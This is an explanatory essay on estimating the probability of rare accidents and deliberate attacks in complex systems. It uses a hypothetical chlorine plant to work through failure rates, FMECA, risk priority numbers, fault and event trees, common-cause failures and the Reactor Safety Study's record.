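# Estimating the probability of accidents and deliberate attacks in complex systems with little data

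## What a failure rate is, and why accidents and attacks are estimated differently

Risk analysis estimates how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. When such events are common, analysts can count them. For example, an insurer with the records of a million drivers can predict fairly well how many will crash next year. The worst failures of complex systems, such as a reactor meltdown or a release of poison gas, have few or no past cases to count, so analysts have to estimate the risk some other way.

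Suppose a chemical plant stores chlorine in a tank, with a single valve between the tank and the open air. Gas can escape because the valve sticks open after a routine operation or because somebody deliberately opens it. The same cloud drifts over the neighbouring town in both cases. How likely is each kind of release next year?

To estimate the risk from the sticking valve, an engineer would start by asking how often valves of that type stick and how often the plant operates this one. A security analyst would ask who might want to gas the town, whether they could reach the valve, and what would stop them. Both might arrive at "1 in 10,000 per year", but the two figures would not mean quite the same thing. AI developers now face both kinds of risk, since a model can do something dangerous through a malfunction, and a user can deliberately try to make it do so.

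### Failures and how to count them

The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform its specified function, and adds that the term is meaningless without a performance specification. The chlorine valve has at least two functions, which are to hold the gas in when it is shut and to open when an operator needs gas. It can therefore fail in several ways, which engineers call failure modes. A count of valve failures is useful only if it specifies the mode, because a valve that stays closed stops production for a day, while one that stays open endangers the town.

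A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have happened, measured in hours, flights, queries or another suitable unit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, which covers the statistics of reactor data, requires the analyst to state that unit. Industry-wide pump counts in *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, lecture notes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), show why. Pumps that normally run all the time failed 225 times in 59,582,350 hours, or about 3.8 times per million hours. Standby pumps, in their first hour of operation, failed 48 times in 437,647 hours, or about 110 times per million hours. Pooling the two groups would give a rate of about 4.5 per million hours, which understates the rate for standby pumps in their first hour by a factor of 24.

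For equipment that sits idle until someone needs it, the analyst divides failures by demands, the occasions on which the equipment has to work, rather than by hours. For explosive valves, which a small charge opens, the same NRC notes give 3 failures in 713 trials, a probability of failure on demand of about 0.4%. Idaho National Laboratory distinguishes two kinds of failure that such a figure can include. A sound valve may fail at the moment it is needed, or a valve may have been broken for months without anyone noticing. A test after maintenance can rule out a hidden defect, but according to the glossary it gives no information about the chance that a sound valve fails on some later demand.

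A rate is also not a probability, though people often treat the two as one. Adams, in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short technical note from NASA, works through the case of land on a "100-year floodplain". The rate λ is one flood per hundred years. If it stays constant, the probability of at least one flood in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

and for ten years this gives about 9.5%. Multiplying rate by time gives 10%, which is close enough. Over two hundred years the multiplication gives 2. That is a perfectly good expected number of floods and an impossible probability, while the formula gives 86%. For small rates and short periods the difference hardly matters, and the slip goes unnoticed until someone carries the habit over to a large fleet or a long period.

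A very small failure rate also does not mean that failures occur at regular intervals, as Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a set of answers to common questions about the NRC's methods. An event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year has an average waiting time of 10,000 years, which they call a theoretical concept; no plant will run that long. The frequency is useful because an analyst can convert it into a probability for a given period and combine it with the frequencies of other events in the same chain.

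### Risk as the answer to three questions

Likelihood is only one part of risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition, in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analysis lists each scenario with its description s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the full set of these triplets (s, p, x).

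This rules out the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence". Suppose the chlorine plant has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a small leak that kills one worker, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release that kills a thousand people in the town. Both products are 0.1 deaths per year, but few people would consider the two situations equivalent, and measures that prevent one may have no effect on the other. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. The NRC has used the triplet ever since, although Siu and colleagues concede that the product remains common, even in some NRC documents, because it is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

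An obvious objection to any such list is that it is finite, while things can go wrong in infinitely many ways. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding one more line, "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. They admit that this looks like a trick, but it replaces the objection with a probability about which there is at least some evidence, since anything that had already happened would have its own line. Adding the line does not show that this probability is small. The person who walks up to the valve may well be missing from the explicit list too, since the NRC's lecture notes include sabotage and terrorism among the known gaps in the risk analyses of nuclear plants.

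### Accidents and attacks

A harmful event is a deliberate attack if someone intends the harm and an accident if no one does, even if a person caused it. For example, a tired operator who opens the wrong valve causes an accident, but a dismissed employee who opens the same valve to cause harm commits an attack.

Engineers are willing to include tired operators' errors in their calculations. The lexicon of IADC, the drilling contractors' association, defines *Random Failure* to include errors from inattention, stress and tiredness as well as the physical degradation of hardware. Nobody can predict when the next such error will happen, but the errors may occur at a steady rate over many shifts. A dismissed employee considering an attack has no such rate, because he acts if he thinks it worthwhile, and that depends partly on the plant.

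*Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, by Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues, treats this dependence as central. Storms hit a power grid equally often whether the grid is sturdy or flimsy. But terrorists decide where to direct their effort by estimating their costs and chance of success from what they know about the system, so the frequency of attacks depends partly on the defences.

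Suppose the manager of the chlorine plant fits a lock that defeats half of all attempts to open the valve. If the number of attempts stays the same, successful attacks fall by half. If would-be attackers see the lock and give up, successful attacks fall by more than half. If they turn to the unguarded pipe behind the tank, the town is hardly any safer. Pieters and colleagues describe both of these departures from a proportional reduction. Companies and governments are reluctant to share records of security incidents, but Pieters and colleagues conclude that even complete records would not show the manager how attackers will respond to the new lock, because they would describe attackers who faced the old defences.

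Some attacks resemble accidents. A computer virus is written with bad intentions, but if it spreads at random, whether it hits any one victim is largely a matter of chance, much like an accident. Pieters and colleagues allow that an ordinary event rate may be adequate for such a virus. The difficulty arises with attackers who choose their targets.

### Randomness, ignorance and events that have never happened

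The sticking valve involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even an engineer who knew its failure rate exactly could not predict on which operation it would stick, because the sticking is random. This randomness is called aleatory uncertainty. Engineers also don't know the exact rate, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. More data will reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

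Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the question being asked. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. The NRC's notes give the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. That content varies randomly among the welds in a large plant, so it is an aleatory uncertainty for a weld picked at random, but it is epistemic for one particular weld because an inspector could in principle measure it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, report that engineers understand the distinction well but still often mix the two in their calculations. They argue that where data are poor, analysts should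 report a range or a distribution for the failure probability, because a single number hides what the analyst does not know.

NRC guidance divides lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. For the valve, the analyst may not know the failure rate (parameter), may have the wrong formula, perhaps because the rate rises with age (model), or may have left out a path by which the gas can escape (completeness).

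Uncertainty about attacks comes mostly from not knowing what someone has done or plans to do. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is relative to the observer, using the example of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching inside was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. They would have disagreed because the man did not know about the attack. Likewise, a manager is uncertain whether an employee is planning to open the chlorine valve next month, but the employee is much less uncertain.

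Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability, which makes it meaningful to give a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an attack that has never happened. They define frequency as the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and probability as a degree of belief. They use frequency only to set the scale for probability. Suppose a basket holds 10,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons. Giving the attack a probability of 1 in 10,000 means being exactly as confident that it will happen as that a blindfolded person will draw one particular coupon. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as the typical one-off case.

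An analyst can say more about the valve, because the situation repeats or could repeat. The analyst can imagine the plant running for millions of years, ask how often the valve would stick, and express uncertainty about the answer as a probability distribution over that frequency, for example by being 90% confident that the valve sticks open less than once in a thousand years. Kaplan calls this format "probability of frequency" and considers it the most useful one. It fits attacks less well, because it is unclear which attackers to include in the imagined millions of years, or whether they would remember the earlier attempts. So a longer record could in principle check the engineer's estimate of 1 in 10,000, while the security analyst's is mainly a degree of belief about what a few people want and are able to do.

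A degree of belief need not be arbitrary. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Kaplan and Garrick hold that two people with the same total evidence must arrive at the same probability. That standard is hard to meet because two analysts rarely share all their background knowledge, especially about attackers. A single outcome is also a weak test of a probability. Siu and colleagues compare a risk analysis to the odds for two dice. Seven is the most likely total, with a probability of only about 17%, and a roll of twelve does not refute the odds. They are right, but the same reasoning makes it hard to show that an estimate for a very rare event is wrong.

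### Two routes to an estimate

Analysts estimate the probability of an accident by building up from components. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Apostolakis describes how the analyst first defines the end states to avoid, such as gas over the town, and then the disturbances to normal operation that could lead there if nothing contained them. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part review of how things can break, helps to fill in the list. The plant as a whole may never have failed, but similar valves and pumps have failed elsewhere. Idaho National Laboratory compiles such component records for American reactors, and one update uses data from 2006 to 2020. The analyst then combines the component figures into a probability for the whole system. Where a few whole-system accidents have occurred, Siu and colleagues object to simply dividing their number by years of operation,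 because this treats every plant as identical in design and operating conditions, and the risk depends heavily on both.

To estimate the probability of an attack, the analyst asks who might attack, what they want, what means they have and what opportunities the system offers them. Pieters and colleagues derive the frequency of attempts from facts such as the number of adversaries, their incentives, their risk of detection or punishment, and the resources an attack requires, rather than from past incidents. In the terms of the security literature, this frequency is the threat, and the analyst must separately judge the vulnerability (how likely an attempt is to succeed) and the consequence (how much damage would follow). This method has no equivalent of the millions of pump-hours. It relies on a model of a rational attacker and a judgement of his resources, and the estimate can be no better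 than those.

On either route, Bayesian updating revises an estimate when new evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity such as the valve's failure rate, which may come from data on similar valves at other plants. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each value by its likelihood, the probability of the new evidence if that value were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution, the posterior, gives more weight than the prior did to values that made the evidence likely, so even a year in which nothing happened shifts the estimate a little.

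## From failure modes to failure rates

To estimate the probability of a major release from the chlorine plant, an engineer usually begins with FMEA, the part-by-part review of how things can break. The US military issued a procedure for this in 1949, NASA used it in the Apollo programme, and it later spread to car making, food production and hospitals. FMEA alone can produce a list of failures without probabilities. A criticality analysis estimates how often each failure would do serious harm, and engineers call the combination FMECA.

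### Filling in the worksheet

Many engineers still follow the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), although the military cancelled that standard in 1998 without replacing it. The analyst first defines what each part of the system is for, how long and in what conditions it operates, and what counts as a failure. Diagrams then show which parts depend on which. If the design drawings are finished, the analyst can go through the hardware item by item. Early in a project there may be no hardware to list, so the analyst works from functions instead, such as "keep the chlorine in the tank".

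The next step is to list the failure modes. The Department of Defense requires analysts to check at least whether each item could operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output while running, or deliver less than it should. With this checklist, an analyst would see that the chlorine valve could open without a command, which someone thinking only about stuck valves might miss.

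The analyst then traces the effects of each failure mode at three levels. Suppose a pump circulates coolant around the chlorine tank. If the pump stops, the local effect is that the coolant stops moving. At the next level, the tank warms and its pressure rises. The end effect, for the plant as a whole, could be that a relief valve opens and vents chlorine into the air. The analyst also records the probable causes on the worksheet, along with how operators would find out and anything that would limit the damage, such as a backup pump.

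Severity depends on the worst consequence the mode could have. The Department of Defense uses four categories: catastrophic (I) for possible death or loss of a whole weapon system, critical (II) for severe injury or major damage, marginal (III) for minor injury or damage that causes delay, and minor (IV) for a failure that only requires unscheduled repair. Finally, the analyst proposes a remedy and repeats the analysis for any part that the designers change. According to the Department of Defense, probably the greatest criticism of FMECA is that it has done little to improve designs, mainly because analysts deliver it too late or work apart from the designers.

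An invented worksheet for the plant might include these four rows:

| Item and function | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | Effect on the plant | How staff notice | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve: holds gas in | Stays open | Corrosion | Gas keeps flowing | Chlorine may reach the town | Position sensor | I | Second valve in series |
| Outlet valve: lets gas out | Stays closed | Seized stem | No flow | Production stops for a day | Flow meter | III | Monthly exercise of the valve |
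| Gas detector: raises the alarm | Stays silent | Worn-out sensor | No alarm | None, unless gas is leaking | Nobody notices | I | Monthly test with sample gas |
| Coolant pump: keeps the tank cold | Stops while running | Worn bearing | Coolant stops moving | Relief valve may vent chlorine | Temperature alarm | I | Standby pump |

An FMEA normally considers each failure alone, and a failure of the gas detector would do no harm by itself. But nobody would notice it, and the Department of Defense requires the analyst to consider hidden failures together with a second failure. A gas leak with no alarm could kill people, so the detector goes into category I.

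Three of the four rows are now in category I, and severity alone does not tell the plant's manager which to fix first.

### The criticality number

To compare failure modes within a severity category, the analyst calculates a criticality number for each one:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate and t is the operating time. The failure mode ratio α is the share of the part's failures that occur in this mode, so the ratios for all of a part's modes add up to one. The probability that the mode, if it occurs, leads to the effect that determined its severity category is β.

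Suppose the coolant pump fails 10 times per million hours. Sudden stops make up 30% of its failures, and half of those lead to a release because the operators do not restore cooling in time. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks,

C = 0.5 × 0.3 × (10 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 = 0.0015

This is the expected number of releases from sudden pump stops in that period. The formula assumes a constant failure rate and a small λ, as the software maker ReliaSoft points out in its documentation. When C is this small, it is also very close to the probability of at least one release.

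The pump can also cause a release by running but moving too little coolant. If another 20% of its failures are of this kind, and one in ten of these ends in a release, that adds 0.0002, for a category I total of 0.0017. The remaining half of its failures might be small leaks that only interrupt production. The analyst totals these separately because they belong to a lower severity category. A grid with severity on one axis and criticality on the other then shows which modes are both severe and frequent.

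Catalogues of past failures can supply α. In one American catalogue from 1991, 55% of relay failures were failures to trip, 26% were trips that should not have happened, and 19% were short circuits. The type of failure matters because a safety relay that never trips may be deadly, while one that trips needlessly is a nuisance.

β usually has less evidence behind it, and the Department of Defense describes it as the analyst's judgement. Its guidance assigns 1 to an actual loss, values between 0.10 and 1 to a "probable" loss, values up to 0.10 to a "possible" loss, and 0 to no effect. Two analysts could therefore agree that a release is "probable" after a pump stop, choose 0.11 and 0.99, and get criticality numbers that differ by a factor of nine.

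Analysts without failure rates can instead assign each failure mode one of five verbal levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". These levels are easy to misread. A mode may count as "frequent" if it accounts for more than 20% of the overall probability of failure, so even a very reliable pump can have a "frequent" failure mode.

Another extension, failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), is designed for equipment that checks itself. The engineer William Goble named it in 1994. It splits each failure rate into failures the automatic checks would catch and failures they would miss. Suppose the chlorine valve sticks open twice per million hours and its position sensor detects 90% of these failures. Undetected failures then occur at a rate of 0.2 per million hours. The sensor doesn't make the valve stick less often, but it usually gives the operators a chance to close something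 else. The analyst gets the 90% by going through the ways the valve's components could fail and judging whether the sensor would register each one. Overlooking a failure mode therefore makes both the failure rate and the detection figure wrong.

### Where the failure rate comes from

The best source for λ is a test of the same equipment under the conditions it will operate in. When there is no such test, the Department of Defense allows records of similar items in similar use, or a handbook. Items that seem similar can have very different failure rates, such as the standby and running pumps in the NRC's counts, which differ 29-fold. Any error in λ changes the criticality number by the same factor.

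For some parts, the sources disagree far more than that. In *Essence of accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data in risk assessment*, Nair compared five sources for the failure rate of a gasket, the seal between two joined surfaces. The highest figure, 0.026 per year, was 5,200 times the lowest, 0.000005. Some of this gap may reflect different gaskets or different definitions of failure, but an analyst who looks up only "gasket" can get either number.

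The choice of data can also decide whether a plant passes a safety test. Nair calculated the risk from one offshore installation using two sets of data. With British records of offshore hydrocarbon releases, most of the risk curve stayed within the accepted limit. With rates meant for planning decisions around onshore plants, the same installation exceeded the limit for accidents that kill up to five people. Nair considers the offshore records more appropriate, and that seems right, but a newly invented component has no obviously appropriate database.

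For electronics, the most influential handbook has been the US military's MIL-HDBK-217. It starts from a base failure rate for a type of part and multiplies it by adjustment factors. For one common type of transistor the formula is

λ = λ_b × π_T × π_R × π_S × π_Q × π_E

where λ_b is the base rate and the π factors adjust for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. The analyst then adds up the rates of all the parts. If the total is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), so a rate of 100 failures per million hours means an MTBF of 10,000 hours.

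*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, compares such predictions with results in service. In one set of devices, the measured MTBF ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted one. An audio selector averaged 6,706 hours between failures instead of the predicted 12,400, while a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft, averaged 55,993 hours instead of 4,600. A US Army study of defence systems found predictions that were too optimistic, with predicted MTBFs between 1.2 and 218 times those demonstrated in tests or in the field.

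Handbook predictions might still be useful if they put competing designs in the right order. A 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors gives some evidence on this:

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
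| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The predictions may therefore have had some value for ranking these radios, but nine is a small sample, and a buyer who relied on them would have chosen G over F, even though F lasted almost 15 times as long. The Army study tested the rankings across its defence systems and concluded that the predictions could not support comparisons between those systems.

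The handbook's errors go in both directions. Its predictions are too pessimistic where parts have improved since the last revision. Engineers who extrapolated an old version to a newer memory chip, for example, obtained an MTBF of 13 seconds. Predicted failure rates can also be too low because parts are only one source of failure. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys in which parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems, with the rest coming from sources such as design, manufacturing, software and management. If those shares apply, even perfect rates for every part would understate the failure rate of the whole system by a factor of about 4.5 to 6.

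Peter and colleagues also reject the assumption of a constant failure rate. Parts with manufacturing defects tend to fail early, so the rate falls at first, and wear later raises it. They would replace the handbook with physics-of-failure models, which calculate how long a part will survive particular stresses, such as the repeated heating and cooling that cracks solder. They advocate this rival approach, and Pecht co-wrote some of the studies they cite, but the Army's results support the same conclusion. One proponent of the handbook conceded in 1990 that it was not intended to predict reliability in the field. But physics-of-failure models require knowledge of how people will use the equipment, and they do not easily combine many competing failure modes into a figure for a whole system.

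The objections to the handbook are strong, but they apply less to failure rates in general. A plant with long records of its own pumps can use them instead of a catalogue of obsolete parts, and can check whether the pumps fail more often as they age. Even so, the Department of Defense regards criticality numbers as based on subjective judgements and says they should indicate only relative priorities. An analyst who wants to treat 0.0015 as a real frequency of chlorine releases needs better evidence for each term than the standard requires.

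### Multiplying scores instead of rates

Many organisations use a risk priority number (RPN) instead of failure rates. A team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect, so the worst possible RPN is 1,000.

Suppose the team scores a chlorine tank rupture as 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Its RPN is 40. A leaking coolant seal scores 4, 4 and 3, for an RPN of 48. If the manager works down the list, he or she will address the seal before the tank.

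The scores are only ranks, so an occurrence score of 4 means more often than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as often. Suppose the tank's severity score of 10 stands for a loss of $1 billion and its occurrence score of 2 for once in 100,000 years, while the seal's severity score of 4 stands for $100,000 and its occurrence score of 4 for once in 1,000 years. Leaving aside the detection scores, which are almost equal, the expected loss is $10,000 a year from the tank and $100 a year from the seal. The RPN ranks the tank second even though its expected loss is a hundred times larger.

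Multiplying the scores also loses information. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, and an RPN of 60 can describe a catastrophic failure (10 × 6 × 1) or a trivial one (2 × 5 × 6). The criticality formula avoids this because it keeps severity separate and multiplies probabilities, a rate and a time, whose product is meaningful. The 2019 joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaces the RPN with an "action priority", which rates how much a failure mode needs further measures.

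RPNs also magnify disagreements between teams. If one team gives a failure mode 5 on every scale and another gives it 6, the RPNs are 125 and 216, so the second is 73% higher. Teams may also draw the boundaries of the system differently. If one team stops at the plant's fence and another includes the lorries that deliver the chlorine, they will list different failure modes. Research in healthcare has found that FMEA has limited validity when teams use it in isolation, and problems with scope and organisational boundaries appear to be a major reason.

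### Failures that do not fit the worksheet

Because an FMEA mostly considers one failure at a time, it is poor at finding accidents that require several failures. The National Academies' *Illustrative Risk Analysis Methods* adds that it normally leaves out human actions, interactions between systems, and common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts. For example, the second valve proposed for the chlorine tank might corrode along with the first. Engineers fill part of this gap with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

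The worksheet can still include human error as a cause of hardware failure. A sample worksheet from the National Academies gives a probability of 0.0006 that a rocket motor's case ruptures, and lists poor workmanship and handling damage among the causes. But it has no row for what a technician might do to a motor with no defects.

Design errors are also hard to estimate because records of how similar parts failed don't show them. If an engineer connects a relief valve to a pipe that ends beside the canteen, every part can work as specified and people may still die. The gap in the records matters because the two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite attribute 9% and 21% of failures in electronic systems to design.

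The Department of Defense excluded software from its standard. Engineers have since adapted FMEA to software and, more recently, to AI systems, but a programming error does not have a failure rate the way a bearing does. It can cause the same failure many times in quick succession whenever the triggering conditions occur, and once programmers have corrected it, its past frequency is little help in predicting the next error.

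The Department of Defense has a separate procedure for enemy action, called damage mode and effects analysis. The analyst assumes, for instance, that a weapon of a given kind has hit an aircraft, then works out which parts it would damage and whether the crew could continue the mission. An analyst could treat the chlorine valve similarly by writing "opened deliberately" in the column for causes. The effects already on the worksheet would still apply, but no handbook or maintenance record would contain a λ for deliberate opening.

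## Combining component failures into a system probability, and how the results compared with experience

The worksheet for the chlorine plant included a recommendation to add a standby coolant pump, but an FMEA cannot show how much safer the pump would make the tank. For that, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of a system failure from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. PRA relies mainly on two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees.

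### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

Suppose the plant has an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which can cool the tank alone. Each pump fails on 1 in 100 demands. Both run on the same power supply, which is dead on 1 in 5,000 demands, and both draw coolant through the same valve, which a technician has left closed on 1 in 10,000. The tree for the top event is

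no emergency cooling = power fails OR valve left closed OR (pump A fails AND pump B fails)

If the pumps fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at the AND gate, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. At an OR gate the probabilities add, almost exactly if they are small:

P = 0.0002 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0004

The emergency cooling therefore fails on 1 in 2,500 demands.

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The minimal cut sets in this tree are the power failure, the closed valve, and the failure of both pumps. A power failure together with a broken pump is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the power failure alone is enough. Even without probabilities, the list shows the manager that either the power failure or the closed valve can disable the system by itself, despite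 the two pumps.

Minimal cut sets also prevent an arithmetic mistake. An analyst might draw a separate branch for each pump and include the power supply and the valve in both. Each branch would then fail with a probability of 0.0103, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.0001, a quarter of the right answer. Multiplying is wrong here because the pumps share one power supply and one valve.

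Some failures do not suit the yes-or-no gates of a fault tree. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, point out that a valve may leak instead of being open or closed, and that fires vary in size and in how soon somebody puts them out. A tree that includes only whether a fire starts leaves out these differences, so it models fires crudely.

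### Event trees

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose the chlorine tank's normal cooling stops twice a year. If the emergency cooling also fails, the operators try to move the chlorine to a spare tank, but they fail one time in ten. The relief valve then opens and the gas passes through a scrubber, which should neutralise it but fails one time in 20.

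| Emergency cooling | Operators move the chlorine | Scrubber | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | No harm | 1.9992 |
| Fails | Yes | Not needed | Production stops | 0.00072 |
| Fails | No | Works | Gas vented but neutralised | 0.000076 |
| Fails | No | Fails | Chlorine reaches the town | 0.000004 |

The last figure is 2 × 0.0004 × 0.1 × 0.05, or once in 250,000 years. The 0.0004 comes from the fault tree, and engineers usually join the two methods this way, with fault trees supplying the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. (Some analysts have drawn event trees for terrorist attacks too, with branches for the attacker's decisions.)

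Each probability in an event tree has to take account of what has already gone wrong. Suppose the scrubber's fan runs on the same power supply as the pumps. Half of all failures of the emergency cooling are power failures, and in those cases the scrubber cannot work either. The frequency of the worst outcome becomes

2 × 0.1 × (0.0002 × 1 + 0.0002 × 0.05) = 0.000042

which is more than ten times higher, although every piece of equipment is as reliable as before.

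### When redundant parts fail together

The shared power supply is in the tree because the analyst knows about it. Many other shared causes are harder to list. Both pumps may have seals from the same bad batch, for example, or the same technician may have filled both with the wrong oil. The beta-factor model covers all such causes with a single number, β, which is the fraction of a pump's failures whose cause also disables the other pump. (It has nothing to do with the β in the criticality formula.) If each pump fails on demand with probability Q, the probability that both fail is

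P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term is the probability of a shared cause, and the second is the probability that the pumps fail separately on the same occasion. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05,

P = 0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059

or about 5.9 in 10,000. If the pumps were independent, the figure would be 1 in 10,000, so a shared cause behind only 5% of failures makes the loss of both pumps six times as likely.

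In the model, extra pumps also reduce the risk only so far. Three independent pumps would fail together once in a million demands. If the shared causes disable all three, the figure is about 5 in 10,000, hardly better than with two. Buying the second pump from a different manufacturer would help more than adding a third, if it halved β.

β is hard to measure because maintenance records contain few double failures. If β is 1%, the two pumps fail together about 2 times in 10,000, and if it is 10%, about 11 times. Estimates for real equipment can also change substantially. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, re-examined the data on the Shuttle's auxiliary power units, and their estimated probability of a common-cause failure of these units during re-entry roughly doubled, to 1 in 7,350 per mission.

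### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large test of these methods was on American nuclear reactors. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of the risk from reactor accidents. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called by its report number, WASH-1400.

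Reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years in the United States, and none of their cores had melted. That record was far too short to show how rare a core melt was, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability. They used event trees to trace thousands of paths from two kinds of initiating event: a loss of coolant, for example through a broken pipe, and a "transient", such as a loss of outside power, after which the reactor has to shut down and stay cool. They then used fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system would fail, based on records of failed pumps, pipes and valves and on estimates of errors by operators and maintenance staff. To estimate the harm, the team used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

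The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that hardly anyone would die in the most likely kind of core melt. It put the probability of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that is 1 in a million per year, about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American population centre. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

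After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included both critics and defenders of the study. They called the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated factor of 5 understated the uncertainty.

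The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not adequately accounted for common-cause failures, which probably made the estimate too low. The team had also left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this made the estimate too high. In one statistical step, the team increased the probability of each accident category by 10% of the probability of the categories on either side. For the least likely categories, this addition was far larger than the probability the team had calculated. The reviewers called the step "plain wrong", even though it had increased the estimated risk. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

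Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, then sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. The commission did support wider use of the method. Although others thought the figure too low, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concludes that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and could be too low by a factor of 4 at most. It agrees that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

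### The reactor record

In March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cores melted again at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares these three accidents with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate.

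If the calculated rate had been right, we would have expected 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. So the estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, though the observed rate is within the factor of 5 that Rasmussen's team allowed for.

How far the estimate was off depends on which accidents count:

| What the analyst counts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the calculated rate |
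|---|---|---|
| Only accidents from known risks (Fukushima) | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Each melted reactor, including three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

Benjamin and colleagues give three of these counts; the count of melted reactors comes from dividing the same 15,000 reactor-years by five. They leave Three Mile Island out of the known risks because Rasmussen's team had not allowed for operators lacking adequate instruments to diagnose the problem. They leave out Chernobyl because the operators caused it by actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Some people would also exclude Fukushima, on the grounds that analysts had underestimated the danger. Benjamin and colleagues reply that one accident of that type is not enough to rule out bad luck.

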